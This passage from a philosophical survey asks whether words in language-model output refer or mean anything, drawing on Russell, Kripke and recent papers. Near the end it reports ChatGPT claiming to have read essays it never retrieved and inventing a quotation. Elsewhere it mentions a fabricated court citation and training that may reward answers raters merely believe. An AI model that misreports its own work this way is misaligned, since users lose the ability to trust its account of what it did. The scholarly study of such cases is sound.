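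For the condition about selection, they rely mainly on the training that follows text prediction. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers purely for factual accuracy, and the training makes the preferred answers more likely. It then strengthens internal states that help the model produce true answers. Those states persist because of the information they carry, and their success depends on how things are as well as on which words usually go together.

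The "known" and "unknown" features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma may be an example of selection for carrying information. Their results suggested that later training used a mechanism already present in the base model to make the model decline questions. The information these features carry may concern what the model can recall more than what exists.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about text prediction alone. The immediate task concerns only words, but a model may need to keep track of something else to do it well. Their clearest example is models trained only to predict the moves in records of a board game. Some of these models develop internal states that represent the board position, and researchers can change the predicted moves by altering those states.

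All of this concerns the third question about a model's descriptions, whether the system refers to anything. It is not supposed to show that models understand language or have minds. The answer is specific to each internal state, so one state might be about uranium while another is about nothing outside the text. The answer could also vary within a larger system. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the bearer of content in a system with memory and tools is the language model, a planning component or the whole arrangement.

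The account does not fully answer Putnam. If training selects a state because it helps with questions about cats, that state may also have carried information about small furry pets or about what people write under the heading "cat", and the selection history may not determine which of these it represents. In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside such worries about exactly what a state represents as misguided in a scientific theory. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain behavior, but it leaves open whether the state refers to cats or only to something closely related to them. Their blog post raises the possibility that a model's contents do not match human concepts at all, which makes the question harder to set aside.

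The raters are another weak point. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that a model's selection history depends on the people who rate its answers for its link with the world. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whether or not anyone notices, but a model that invents a convincing court decision loses nothing unless a rater notices. Training may therefore select for answers that raters believe, at least where they can't easily check them. This objection applies to unaided raters, however. If the reward depends on whether a citation matches a database or a program runs, a persuasive answer that fails the test earns no reward.

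Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts much of the account but thinks it oversimplifies reference. He calls the fault "referential atomism", which means treating reference as a link from one expression to one thing. In practice, we judge whether someone is referring to Paris by how they use the word over time, including whether they can distinguish the French city from Paris, Texas, accept corrections, and connect the city with the Louvre. Rhee calls this organized set of abilities a *referential profile*. He thinks people form profiles through perception, memory and shared life, and that a model can acquire a derivative kind from the traces these leave in text.

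This describes well what a model has to do with a word like "Paris", which needs different treatment in a question about capitals than in one about Texas. But a profile is a set of relations, so it can't by itself explain why it is a profile of Paris. To explain that, Rhee relies on the human practices behind the text, just as the account he criticizes does, so his proposal is best seen as an addition to that account.

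A more serious challenge concerns what causes a model's output. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, proposes that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help explain what it does. She argues that language models fail this test because patterns in where words occur, of the kind Harris studied, are enough to explain their success. A program that tracks only these patterns will produce text that looks meaningful. She says its behavior "piggybacks on human capacities" for meaningful language. She thinks ChatGPT's additional training does not change this.

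Titus is right that meaningful-looking text is not enough, but she relies heavily on what the training rewards. A system trained to predict words can do so by tracking something other than words, as the board-game models do. If changing a model's internal record of the board changes its predicted moves in the right way, an explanation that mentions the board is better than one that mentions only word frequencies. Titus considers such tests promising, though she found the evidence weak when she wrote. It is hard to know how far the result extends, because a board game has a few strict rules and a small number of positions, and most of what people write about has neither.

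Her test is also a test of understanding. A model could fail it and still produce descriptions that denote.

### Pictures and bodies

Many current models accept images as well as text. This resembles Harnad's proposed solution to the symbol grounding problem, which was to connect symbols with sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation with another, and doesn't explain how the sensory one comes to be about anything. In their view, a model that takes in images needs the right training history, or its states may represent only patterns of pixels. They don't think attaching a robot body to a language model helps either, if the model only translates instructions into commands for it. So neither images nor a body is sufficient for reference, and if their argument about text is right, neither is necessary.

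Titus extends her criticism to image models such as DALL-E. She argues that learning which captions go with which pictures is still learning what tends to occur together, and that this doesn't require meaning any more than learning which words occur together does.

The example of the three animals leads to a similar conclusion, that pictures help only if causes count. A photograph of Tom adds another item to the pattern in the text, and we could pair Felix with the photograph as easily as with the name "Tom". We pair the photograph with Tom because light from Tom produced it. But if causes count, text already had a weaker and less direct connection of the same kind. A photograph is still an improvement, since it doesn't depend on what somebody chose to write.

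Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer models that go further by learning from images, language and a robot's movements together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Training strengthens some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. If such a robot reaches for "the red block" and closes its gripper on air, it has failed in much the way the frog fails, and the failure doesn't depend on a judge disapproving of a sentence. These systems come closest to meeting Cojocariu's objection, at least for blocks and cups. They don't help with descriptions of medieval kings, whom robots, like people, have to learn about from books.

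Russell would not have accepted any of this as acquaintance, because a camera can register red without anything being aware of it. But a robot can use its camera to help check whether "the red block on the table" denotes anything without being acquainted with red in his sense, because it only has to detect whether there is exactly one red block on the table.

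## Names in model output and the history of their use

A definite description contains a condition and denotes the one thing that meets it. A name such as "Peano" contains no condition, so something else has to connect it with the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Russell thought a description in the speaker's mind made the connection. On his view, a language model's "Peano" could pick out Peano only if the model associated the name with a description that fits him and nobody else. Most philosophers have given up this view of names, and some now argue that a model's names may refer to people even when the model has hardly any correct information about them.

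### Gödel and Schmidt

Kripke's example of Aristotle dying at age two concerned what might have happened. Another of his arguments concerns what speakers actually know. In lectures at Princeton in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, he discussed the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. (Roughly, he proved that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic.)

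Suppose a man named Schmidt really proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. If "Gödel" abbreviates "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", it stands for Schmidt. Then everyone who has said "Gödel was born in Brno" was talking about Schmidt without realizing it. That seems plainly wrong. They were talking about Gödel, and falsely believed that he had found the proof.

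Other speakers have true but insufficient information. Someone may know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which fits many people, and still refer to Cicero. A defender of descriptions can offer "the man whom the people I learned the name from were talking about". That description may well fit the right man, but only because those people had already referred to him, and it does not explain how they did so.

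Kripke's explanation begins with a first naming, which he called a baptism. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people pick up the name, and it passes "from link to link". A speaker at the far end of this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if he cannot remember where he heard the name or distinguish Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. Whoever learns the name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark does not have this intention, so he starts a new chain.

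Kripke offered his causal chain account of names as a picture, not as a theory with exact conditions, and it needs some adjustment. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood local usage and applied the name to the island, so its reference changed even though everyone in the chain intended to preserve it. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information that people associate with it.

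Both accounts are forms of *externalism about reference*, the view that what a word refers to depends on the history and surroundings of its use, not only on what is in the user's head.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. They start with two occurrences of "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the first, some ants at a picnic wander into a pattern in the sand that looks just like this sentence, but they have said nothing about anyone. In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the sentence as a text message. His message is false, because Gödel found the proof, but it is still about Peano, so his "Peano" must refer to Peano.

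Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article that consisted only of that false sentence. The only substantial description he could offer fits Gödel. Even "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano" might not fit, because both men's contemporaries might have called them "Georg Kreisel" and later generations might have renamed them. Luke would still be referring to Peano in that case. He differs from the ants because his use of the name traces back through the article and earlier writers to Peano himself.

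Hilary Putnam extended the point to words for kinds of things with two examples. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false, so his "beech" refers to beeches. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before modern chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

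The argument about models can be set out in five steps:

1. What a name refers to depends on the history of its use. A user needs no contact with its bearer and no correct beliefs about him beyond trivial ones.
2. People used the names in a model's training text to refer, so "Peano" in that text has a history that leads back to Peano.
3. If a model's use of "Peano" continues this history in the right way, its "Peano" refers to Peano.
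4. Models such as ChatGPT use language in apparently ordinary ways, which is some reason to count them as part of our speech community and their use as continuing its history.
5. So a model's "Peano" may refer to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen answer the objection that models receive only form, and that form does not determine reference. They reply that the inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of referential use". A model does not need access to these histories. Luke's words refer even though he has no access to their history either, and is wrong about what that history leads back to. Lewis makes a similar reply to Putnam about the three animals, that a causal connection has to exist but nobody has to describe it.

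Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument, and they ask only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model does (speaker's reference). They regard step 4 as the open question, because perhaps nobody can take part in a speech community without intending to use words as its members do. They reject a demanding version of this requirement, on which Luke would have to intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since he would then be referring to Gödel. A lighter version requires only an implicit intention to go along with other people's usage, of the kind a small child might have. Luke meets this requirement and ants do not, but models are a much harder case, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave undecided.

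Luke's example doesn't settle whether language models refer. As *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out, a person can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so the examples that support externalism do not show that intentions are unnecessary. Mandelkern and Linzen's closing thought experiment has the same limitation. Its subject, Izzy, has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages, including the one about Peano, and most people would agree that he refers to Peano. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require seeing or touching anything. But nobody doubts that Izzy has intentions, since he also sends "Get me out of here!"

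### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag argues against naive externalism, his name for the idea that a word's history is enough to ground its reference. He relies on the view that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?" and that a good answer has to cite a difference between the two. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. If someone asks why John has it rather than José or Maryan, "He had untreated syphilis and they did not" is a good answer, although only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop paresis.

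The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because people on Earth have encountered H₂O and not XYZ. But that history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was also present whenever people pointed at water and used the word.

Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who in their scientific work use "water" only for pure samples. But chemists vary in what they count as water. A chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept almost anything from the tap, while one studying an isotope-sensitive reaction will not. A naive externalist would also have to explain, without mentioning anyone's beliefs, how the rest of us defer to exactly the right uses.

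The difficulty is real, but it is not specific to machines. It arises for the name "Peano" too, since anyone who pointed at the baby also pointed at his nose, though his parents meant to name the child. The problem is how a word first gets its referent, and people had solved it, one way or another, long before anyone trained a model on their writing. Mandelkern and Linzen can therefore reply that a model only has to inherit the referent. They did invite the criticism, though, by writing that natural histories are what ground reference.

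Another objection from Ostertag, about how names are passed on, is harder to answer. Kripke required an intention at every link of the chain, so an externalist who follows him cannot leave intentions out. Ostertag grants that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if deferring to other speakers is not essential, but he doubts that either is true.

### Koch's substitute for an intention

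Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce still refer. His counterpart to Luke is Martha, who has lived for years with an isolated tribe. She first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If she then asks other people whether this is true, her question is about Obama.

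Koch separates learning a name from using it later. When Martha learns the name, something must ensure that her future use will match that of the people she got it from, and intending to use it as they do would be enough. Afterwards she can use the name automatically, as people usually do, and it keeps its reference unless she decides to use it for something else.

A model trivially meets the later condition, because a system without intentions cannot decide to use a name differently. For the learning stage, Koch argues that the model's design substitutes for the intention, because training makes a model use words as its training texts use them. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like the aardvark, and Koch claims that a model's design excludes them just as well.

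He applies this to proper names and to what he calls *paradigm terms*, whose application depends on sameness with sample cases. "Water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as certain samples. Other paradigm terms are "gold", "tiger" and "electron", and Koch includes words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard". He also thinks that his conclusion survives on Evans's account. The information that a model associates with "Obama" consists of statistics about the surrounding words, and its main source is the man whom the writers of those words had information about. (Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers the whole strategy needlessly controversial.)

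But a model's design does not rule out the aardvark case. If a user asks a chatbot to name a pet aardvark, it may suggest "Napoleon" and then use that name for the animal, not the emperor. Koch could answer that people do this too, and that the context shows which use of the name applies. Mandelkern and Linzen give a similar answer about "Kim won't eat the kiwi". The neighboring words can show whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird, and so can the model's internal representation of the word, without any intention. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. Training makes a model's usage resemble human usage in general, which includes giving old names to new things, so it does not guarantee that each occurrence of "Napoleon" continues the old chain. Rhee complains that a bare historical link from output to object makes reference look too thin. He seems right about this case, because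 something in the current conversation has to determine which link applies.

### Words that nobody could baptize

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept a restricted version of Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion and give another reason to want it. Suppose a model writes a partly wrong biography of Peano. If "Peano" referred to nobody there, we could not say that some of the biography's statements are true and others false.

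They object that the argument covers only names and words for natural kinds, although Mandelkern and Linzen write about "words" in general. "Democracy" and "love" have histories of use too, but those histories do not begin with an object that somebody pointed at. "Here", "now" and "us" depend on who is speaking, where and when, so it is unclear what place "here" could refer to when a model prints it.

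The restriction barely affects Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, since all their examples are names and kind words, and Koch explicitly restricts his own claim. But it matters for descriptions, which mix several sorts of word. In "the present King of France", a chain of use may connect "France" with France, but no chain determines which moment "present" stands for.

Baggio and Murphy also have a more radical objection. They think of words as instructions to systems in the mind, and agree with Strawson that people refer and words do not. On this view Luke refers to Peano because of what goes on in his head, and neither a model nor its words can refer to anything. (They even quote Russell's remark about a failure of "that feeling for reality", and date it to 1905. He made it in 1919, and was complaining about unicorns.)

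They imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences, to show that histories of use don't matter. Suppose it became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that this would have no philosophical importance. But on Mandelkern and Linzen's externalist view, the ant model's "Peano" would not refer to Peano, because no history of use would connect it to him, even if both models printed the same biography. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject externalism about people too, since externalists use the same reasoning to distinguish Luke from the ants.

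Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to call a model's statements true or false. They suggest that its output can be *about* electrons, in the sense of having the same subject matter as a human text, without the model or its words referring to electrons. It is hard to see what difference this would make to someone checking the biography of Peano.

### Wheeler and the designers' intentions

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that training breaks the chain because a model processes people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences with a meaning. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it doesn't matter that Kant was expressing propositions.

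Wheeler thinks that a model instead handles names more or less as detailed descriptions. A theory like Searle's, which associates a name with a bundle of descriptions, would then be roughly true of ChatGPT, although Kripke refuted it for English. If a model had learned about Peano only from Luke's article, its "Peano" would refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and so to Gödel.

Unlike a count of "and", which produces a number, a model trained on texts about Peano reproduces the name "Peano" because people wrote about him. A photocopier doesn't process a page as sentences either, but Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that "Shakespeare" on a photocopy still refers to the poet, even if the page blew into the machine by accident.

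Wheeler's evidence about how models work is also weak, because much of it comes from asking ChatGPT, which said it was repeating published documentation rather than inspecting itself. Its answers do not all favor him either. In one, it wrote that the words a model generates "inherit their referential networks from human sources", which is nearly Koch's position.

On Wheeler's view, chatbots produce true sentences when they succeed in doing what their designers intended. He imagines sharing an e-mail account with his son, who is also named Samuel, and receiving messages from their bank headed "Message for SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. A customer filled in a form, and the bank's program produced the message, as the bank's employees intended. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "70.3 F" displays a truth because somebody designed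 it to show the temperature. If a model came together by pure chance, without designers or human text, its output would be neither true nor false.

The bank has a record that connects each message with one customer, but a model's designers have no such record for Peano, and most of them have probably never thought about him. They can intend only something general, such as that the model should use names as other people do. To find out which man "Peano" refers to, one has to look at how other people have used the name, which leads back to Kripke's chain. So the designers' intentions could supply the intention that Ostertag found missing, but they cannot replace the history of the name's use. Koch could add these intentions to his account without retracting any of it.

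Lederman and Mahowald describe a problem for any appeal to designers. Suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot, and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, for use in other software. It would be odd if the first model's text had a meaning and the second's did not. Wheeler could accept this difference, since he already believes identical marks can differ in meaning because of how they came about.

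### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, which spread what people have written and add nothing new. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a position they call *bibliotechnism*, which adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model can only pass on what people have written, as a library does, and cannot coin a name and use it to tell you something, as a librarian can. If bibliotechnism is right, a model's words refer only *derivatively*, as words on a photocopy do.

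Language models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald begin by showing how such sentences could still be derivative. They imagine a simple program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. The result might be "Plato was born in 1564", which is new, false and about Plato. The name comes from one text and the sentence structure from another, and the program reliably preserves both.

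Copying the words alone would not be enough. A program that picked single words at random might by chance print "Shakespeare was born in 1564." In their judgment, "Shakespeare" would refer, but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of writing. Modern models differ because they preserve *intelligibility*. They produce text that people can understand because they learned from such text, and they would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

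New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts without revealing who it was. It came up with "Marion Starlight", who

- was born in the 18th century;
- attacked France's monarchy in a famous pamphlet;
- was a leading figure in the Revolution;
- had a part in the Committee of Public Safety and grew more and more paranoid;
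- died by execution after an arrest in the Thermidorian Reaction.

They think the name "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre. But no text the model learned from uses the name for him, so it can't have inherited this reference.

One could follow Russell and treat the name as short for "the person who meets all five conditions". Robespierre, Saint-Just and Couthon were all on the Committee and died on the guillotine in Thermidor, so uniqueness depends on the paranoia and the pamphlet. Robespierre is famous for his speeches, and if he wrote no pamphlet that fits, perhaps nobody meets all five conditions and the description is empty. On Searle's theory, a person need only meet enough of the conditions, so the name would probably refer to Robespierre.

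In Kripke's account, people can introduce a name with a description, and Koch thinks a model could in principle do so too. Normally, though, someone has to intend the name for whatever fits the description. In place of that intention, Koch relies on the model being designed to follow earlier usage, but a new name has no earlier usage.

It isn't even clear that GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before writing the clues, since it never printed his name. Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning included "I will call Robespierre Marion Starlight", a bibliotechnist would at least have an old name from which the new one could derive its reference.

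A second example rules out that reply. The model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and uses the names to describe them. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so no earlier text can have referred to them.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the human intentions behind a new name could come from the people who give feedback in training, the designers, the person who writes the prompt or the reader. They answer that a model could do the task without feedback training, for designers with other purposes, or in response to a randomly generated prompt, and they judge that the new name would still refer in each case. A bibliotechnist need not accept that judgment, because the dispute is about whether a name can refer without the relevant intention.

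They think the reader is the most promising option, but worry that it makes meaning too easy to come by. Suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like the English word "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would not be an English word.

The problem disappears if models have intentions of their own. According to *interpretationism*, a theory of mind associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well enough, whether or not it is conscious. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history will infer that Lu teaches students and reads French, and the easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the model believes what it was told. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names in model output are some evidence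 that models have intentions in this undemanding sense.

They also have some sympathy with the simpler solution of denying that the new names mean anything, while keeping the derivative account for the rest of a model's text. This seems quite attractive for "Marion Starlight". A reader who guesses Robespierre has solved a riddle from its clues, and the clues would work just as well if "this person" replaced the name. The solution is less attractive for the picture, where the reader can see the named part.

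### Names that nobody bears

Robespierre existed, but a model can also produce a name for someone who does not exist. Gemma invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, when researchers strengthened its "known" feature. It predicted the tokens of its answer by the same kind of calculation it would use for a real player.

Some empty names in model output come from people. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet inside Mercury's orbit was disturbing Mercury's motion. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. A model trained on their writings passes on the name "Vulcan" just as it passes on "Mercury". Keith Donnellan suggested in 1974 that "Vulcan does not exist" is true because the history of the name, traced back, ends in what he called a *block*, here a mistaken hypothesis, instead of a planet.

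The history of *Matter of Bourguignon* is much shorter. ChatGPT produced the citation, Lee copied it into her brief, and the judges repeated it in their order. Lee and the judges both meant to use the name for whatever case the previous user had cited, as Kripke requires. This chain leads back to a chatbot's output and stops there. (Plenty of people have the surname Bourguignon, but the citation does not go back to any of them in the right way, just as the ants' pattern does not go back to Peano.)

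None of this refutes the chain account, which never implied that every name has a bearer. If anything, it illustrates externalism, since the same mechanism can produce names that refer and names that don't, depending on their histories. But it weakens step 4 of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument as evidence about any particular name. They count models as part of our speech community because models use language in apparently ordinary ways, and "Bourguignon" looked ordinary enough to deceive a lawyer. The example also counts against Koch's claim that a model's design ensures continuity with earlier use, because a model learns from its training texts both names and patterns for making up plausible ones. Koch could limit his claim to names used often and consistently for one thing in the training texts, but a reader can't tell from a model's output which names those are.

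Empty names are also the hardest case for the chain account. Mandelkern and Linzen write that nearly everyone agrees that meaning requires reference. If a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, the name in "Wilson Brown is a basketball player" contributes nothing, which is the problem Russell began with. Yet anyone can understand the sentence and look for the man in the league's records. Russell would have replaced the name with a description, perhaps "the basketball player named Wilson Brown", and counted the sentence as false. His theory gives the wrong result for "Gödel", but it explains rather well how people deal with a name they cannot trace. The judges in Lee's case could not trace "Bourguignon" back to a decision, so they looked for one that fitted the rest of the citation.

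## Descriptions in model output and whether they need a speaker

A name such as "Peano" refers to Peano because of how people have used it, so a language model's "Peano" needs some link to that history. On Russell's theory, however, a definite description denotes the one thing that fits it, even if nobody has ever met or mentioned that thing.

If a model prints "the smallest prime greater than one million", the description denotes 1,000,003, whether or not the model could have worked this out. The two numbers between are not prime, since 1,000,001 is 101 × 9,901 and 1,000,002 is even. No number from 2 to 1,000 divides 1,000,003, which is enough to show that it is prime.

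Somebody has probably mentioned the smallest prime larger than one million before. But if forty random digits replace "one million", the new description almost certainly denotes a number that nobody has mentioned. Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, so there is also a smallest larger one, and there are about 10³⁸ primes with forty digits, far more than people have ever written down. The name "Marion Starlight", which GPT-4 made up, was puzzling because it had no history that could connect it with Robespierre, but a new description can denote something without such a history if exactly one thing meets its condition.

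All this assumes that the words in a model's output have their ordinary English meanings. If they do, then by Russell's definition a description in that output denotes whatever uniquely fits it. But Russell took for granted that the words belonged to meaningful sentences. If ants wandered into the shape of "the smallest prime greater than one million", their trail would denote 1,000,003 only if it were an English phrase rather than something that looked like one. Philosophers disagree about whether a model produces English phrases or only strings that look like them.

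If the output is meaningless, its descriptions denote nothing because they set no condition for anything to meet. "The present King of France" also denotes nothing, but because nobody meets the condition it sets. On this view, ChatGPT's citation of *Bourguignon* would have become a description only when Lee copied it into her brief, meaning to cite a case.

### The argument that the output is meaningless

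In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny the "if" part of the conditional. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat, and on that reading what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helps to determine what "bat" means even when her listeners have good reason to interpret it differently.

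Grammar can be ambiguous too. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" may mean that Frank used a briefcase to hit a boy, or that he hit a boy who was holding one. This matters for Russell because the two readings contain different descriptions, and something must determine which description is present before it can denote by fit. If there are two boys and only one has a briefcase, "the boy with the briefcase" denotes him, but on the reading where Frank used the briefcase, the description is only "the boy", which fits both.

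Many English words are not ambiguous, so a more general argument is needed to cover them. Marks and sounds get their meanings from conventions, which vary. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about the back of a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention determines which convention applies. That intention is not sufficient, because a speaker in Toronto has no reason to expect her audience to think of a car. But proponents of the argument hold that some such intention is always necessary.

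They don't require speakers to think about conventions, because that requirement would rule out small children. The intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the kind of bat that is an animal and another for the kind that is equipment. If a belief that involves the animal concept leads her to say "bat", that connection between thought and word is her implicit intention.

A speaker can also borrow a word's meaning from someone else. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and can't tell which kind the speaker meant, she can report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her "bat" then means whatever the other speaker's did. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that deferring to another speaker in this way also takes an intention, if only an implicit one. They therefore reject Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that a model's words could keep their meanings simply because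 the model got them from a community that uses them.

They deny that models have such intentions because of how models work. Tokens often don't match words or other meaningful units. Engineers can train the same kind of network on brain scans or protein structures, and nothing in the numbers it processes indicates that they stand for language. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue goes to West 4th Street. They argue that a model has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult.

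Some of their claims are too strong. A model encodes "bat" identically for both kinds of bat only in its first step. In later layers, the numbers for each token also depend on the surrounding text. Researchers have also found components that retrieve facts associated with particular names, which is at least something like a memory. anotherpanacea points out that an account of neurons firing would not mention intentions either, although people have them. So a list of the steps in a calculation can't by itself show that the whole system has no intentions. The premise may still be true, but the argument for it is weaker than the argument from ambiguity.

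They also consider logical words, which matter here because Russell analyzed "the" into "there is", "every", "and" and identity. They argue that a model can reliably follow the rules for "and", such as inferring A from "A and B", without meaning *and* by it. An electronic AND gate has the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, and the pattern amounts to "and" only if A and B are already propositions. That seems right, but if "prime" and "greater" have their usual meanings in the output, the argument gives no reason to think that "the" lacks its own.

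### Meaning that readers supply

People learn a great deal from chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the output is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply an *ersatz meaning* by in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English produced the text. For example, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". Nothing determines whether "bat" here means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. But the sentence is relevant to the question only if "bat" means the animal, and the reader is more likely to learn something by taking it that way.

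A reader can treat "the smallest prime greater than one million" in the same way and correctly work out the number. In practice, this differs very little from the phrase having denoted 1,000,003 all along, so the position is hard to refute, but it is also unclear how much it matters whether the position is true.

They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because it preserves the words of someone who had intentions, but they don't think the same is true of a model's output. Suppose a community spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would plausibly be the same as one trained on ours. They conclude that a model is sensitive only to patterns in text, and not to whether anyone can understand it. But a photocopier would also produce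 identical pages in both communities, and the pages would still differ in meaning because the originals did. So the example leaves open whether a model's words could get their meanings from the texts it learned from.

### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe the dispute as a choice between three claims that can't all be true:

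- Chatbot output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the output is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić accept it but deny that meaningful language requires intentions, for people as well as for machines. They set aside whether a chatbot *itself* means anything by its output.

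Their main example is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It printed an invitation to "send over those pieces", and when she asked how it would know which were strongest, it printed that it would read them as an editor would. She sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT printed that the piece was "stunning" without having retrieved it. When she later asked whether it was actually reading her work, it printed that it had read every word and that a line she had never written, "the bit about Instagram as 'a collective adolescent breakdown'", had stuck with it.

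So that description was empty, and on Russell's theory the claim that the bit had stuck with ChatGPT is false, whatever one thinks about machine memory. Stone and Stojnić argue that criticism of this kind takes the meaning of the output for granted, because nobody could call the quotation invented, or the praise unearned, without treating the words as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that ersatz meaning is enough. Guinzburg read the words as English and found them false on that reading. This way of talking is cumbersome, as Stone and Stojnić say, but that doesn't show that it's wrong.

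They have a better argument, based on slips of the tongue. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is false, and the speaker would lose points for it in a trivia contest even if everyone recognized the slip. But the speaker never intended to use the word "rats", with its ordinary meaning or any other.

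Stone and Stojnić explain such cases with psychologists' models of speech production. Each speaker has a *mental lexicon*, a network of stored words. When a speaker wants to mention a dog, the concept activates the entry for "dog", and some of the activation spreads to related entries such as "cat" and "bone". The most active entry is selected, and later steps give it a grammatical form and a pronunciation. Sometimes the wrong entry is selected, and a person who wants a tennis racket asks for a "tennis bat". The selected entry determines which word the person has produced. It is an entry for that word because of its history, which goes back through other speakers to whoever coined the word. "Racket" for the equipment and "racket" for a noise have separate origins, so they are different words. A word that a speaker produces has its conventional meaning regardless of what the speaker wanted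 to say.

They argue that models also select words with the right history. During training, the internal representations of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those near "din" and "banging", because separating them improves the model's predictions. The trained model then uses these representations to choose what to print. No such selection occurs when a gust of wind happens to sound like "Spain". A model also doesn't have to follow conventions deliberately, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to obey the rules.

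This account also gives the right result for Sita, who said something false because she had selected the word for the animal. The two theories are closer than their conclusions suggest. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention connects an internal state to a word, and selecting an entry makes much the same kind of connection. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require the internal state to be a concept of bats, whereas Stone and Stojnić require it to be an entry with the right history.

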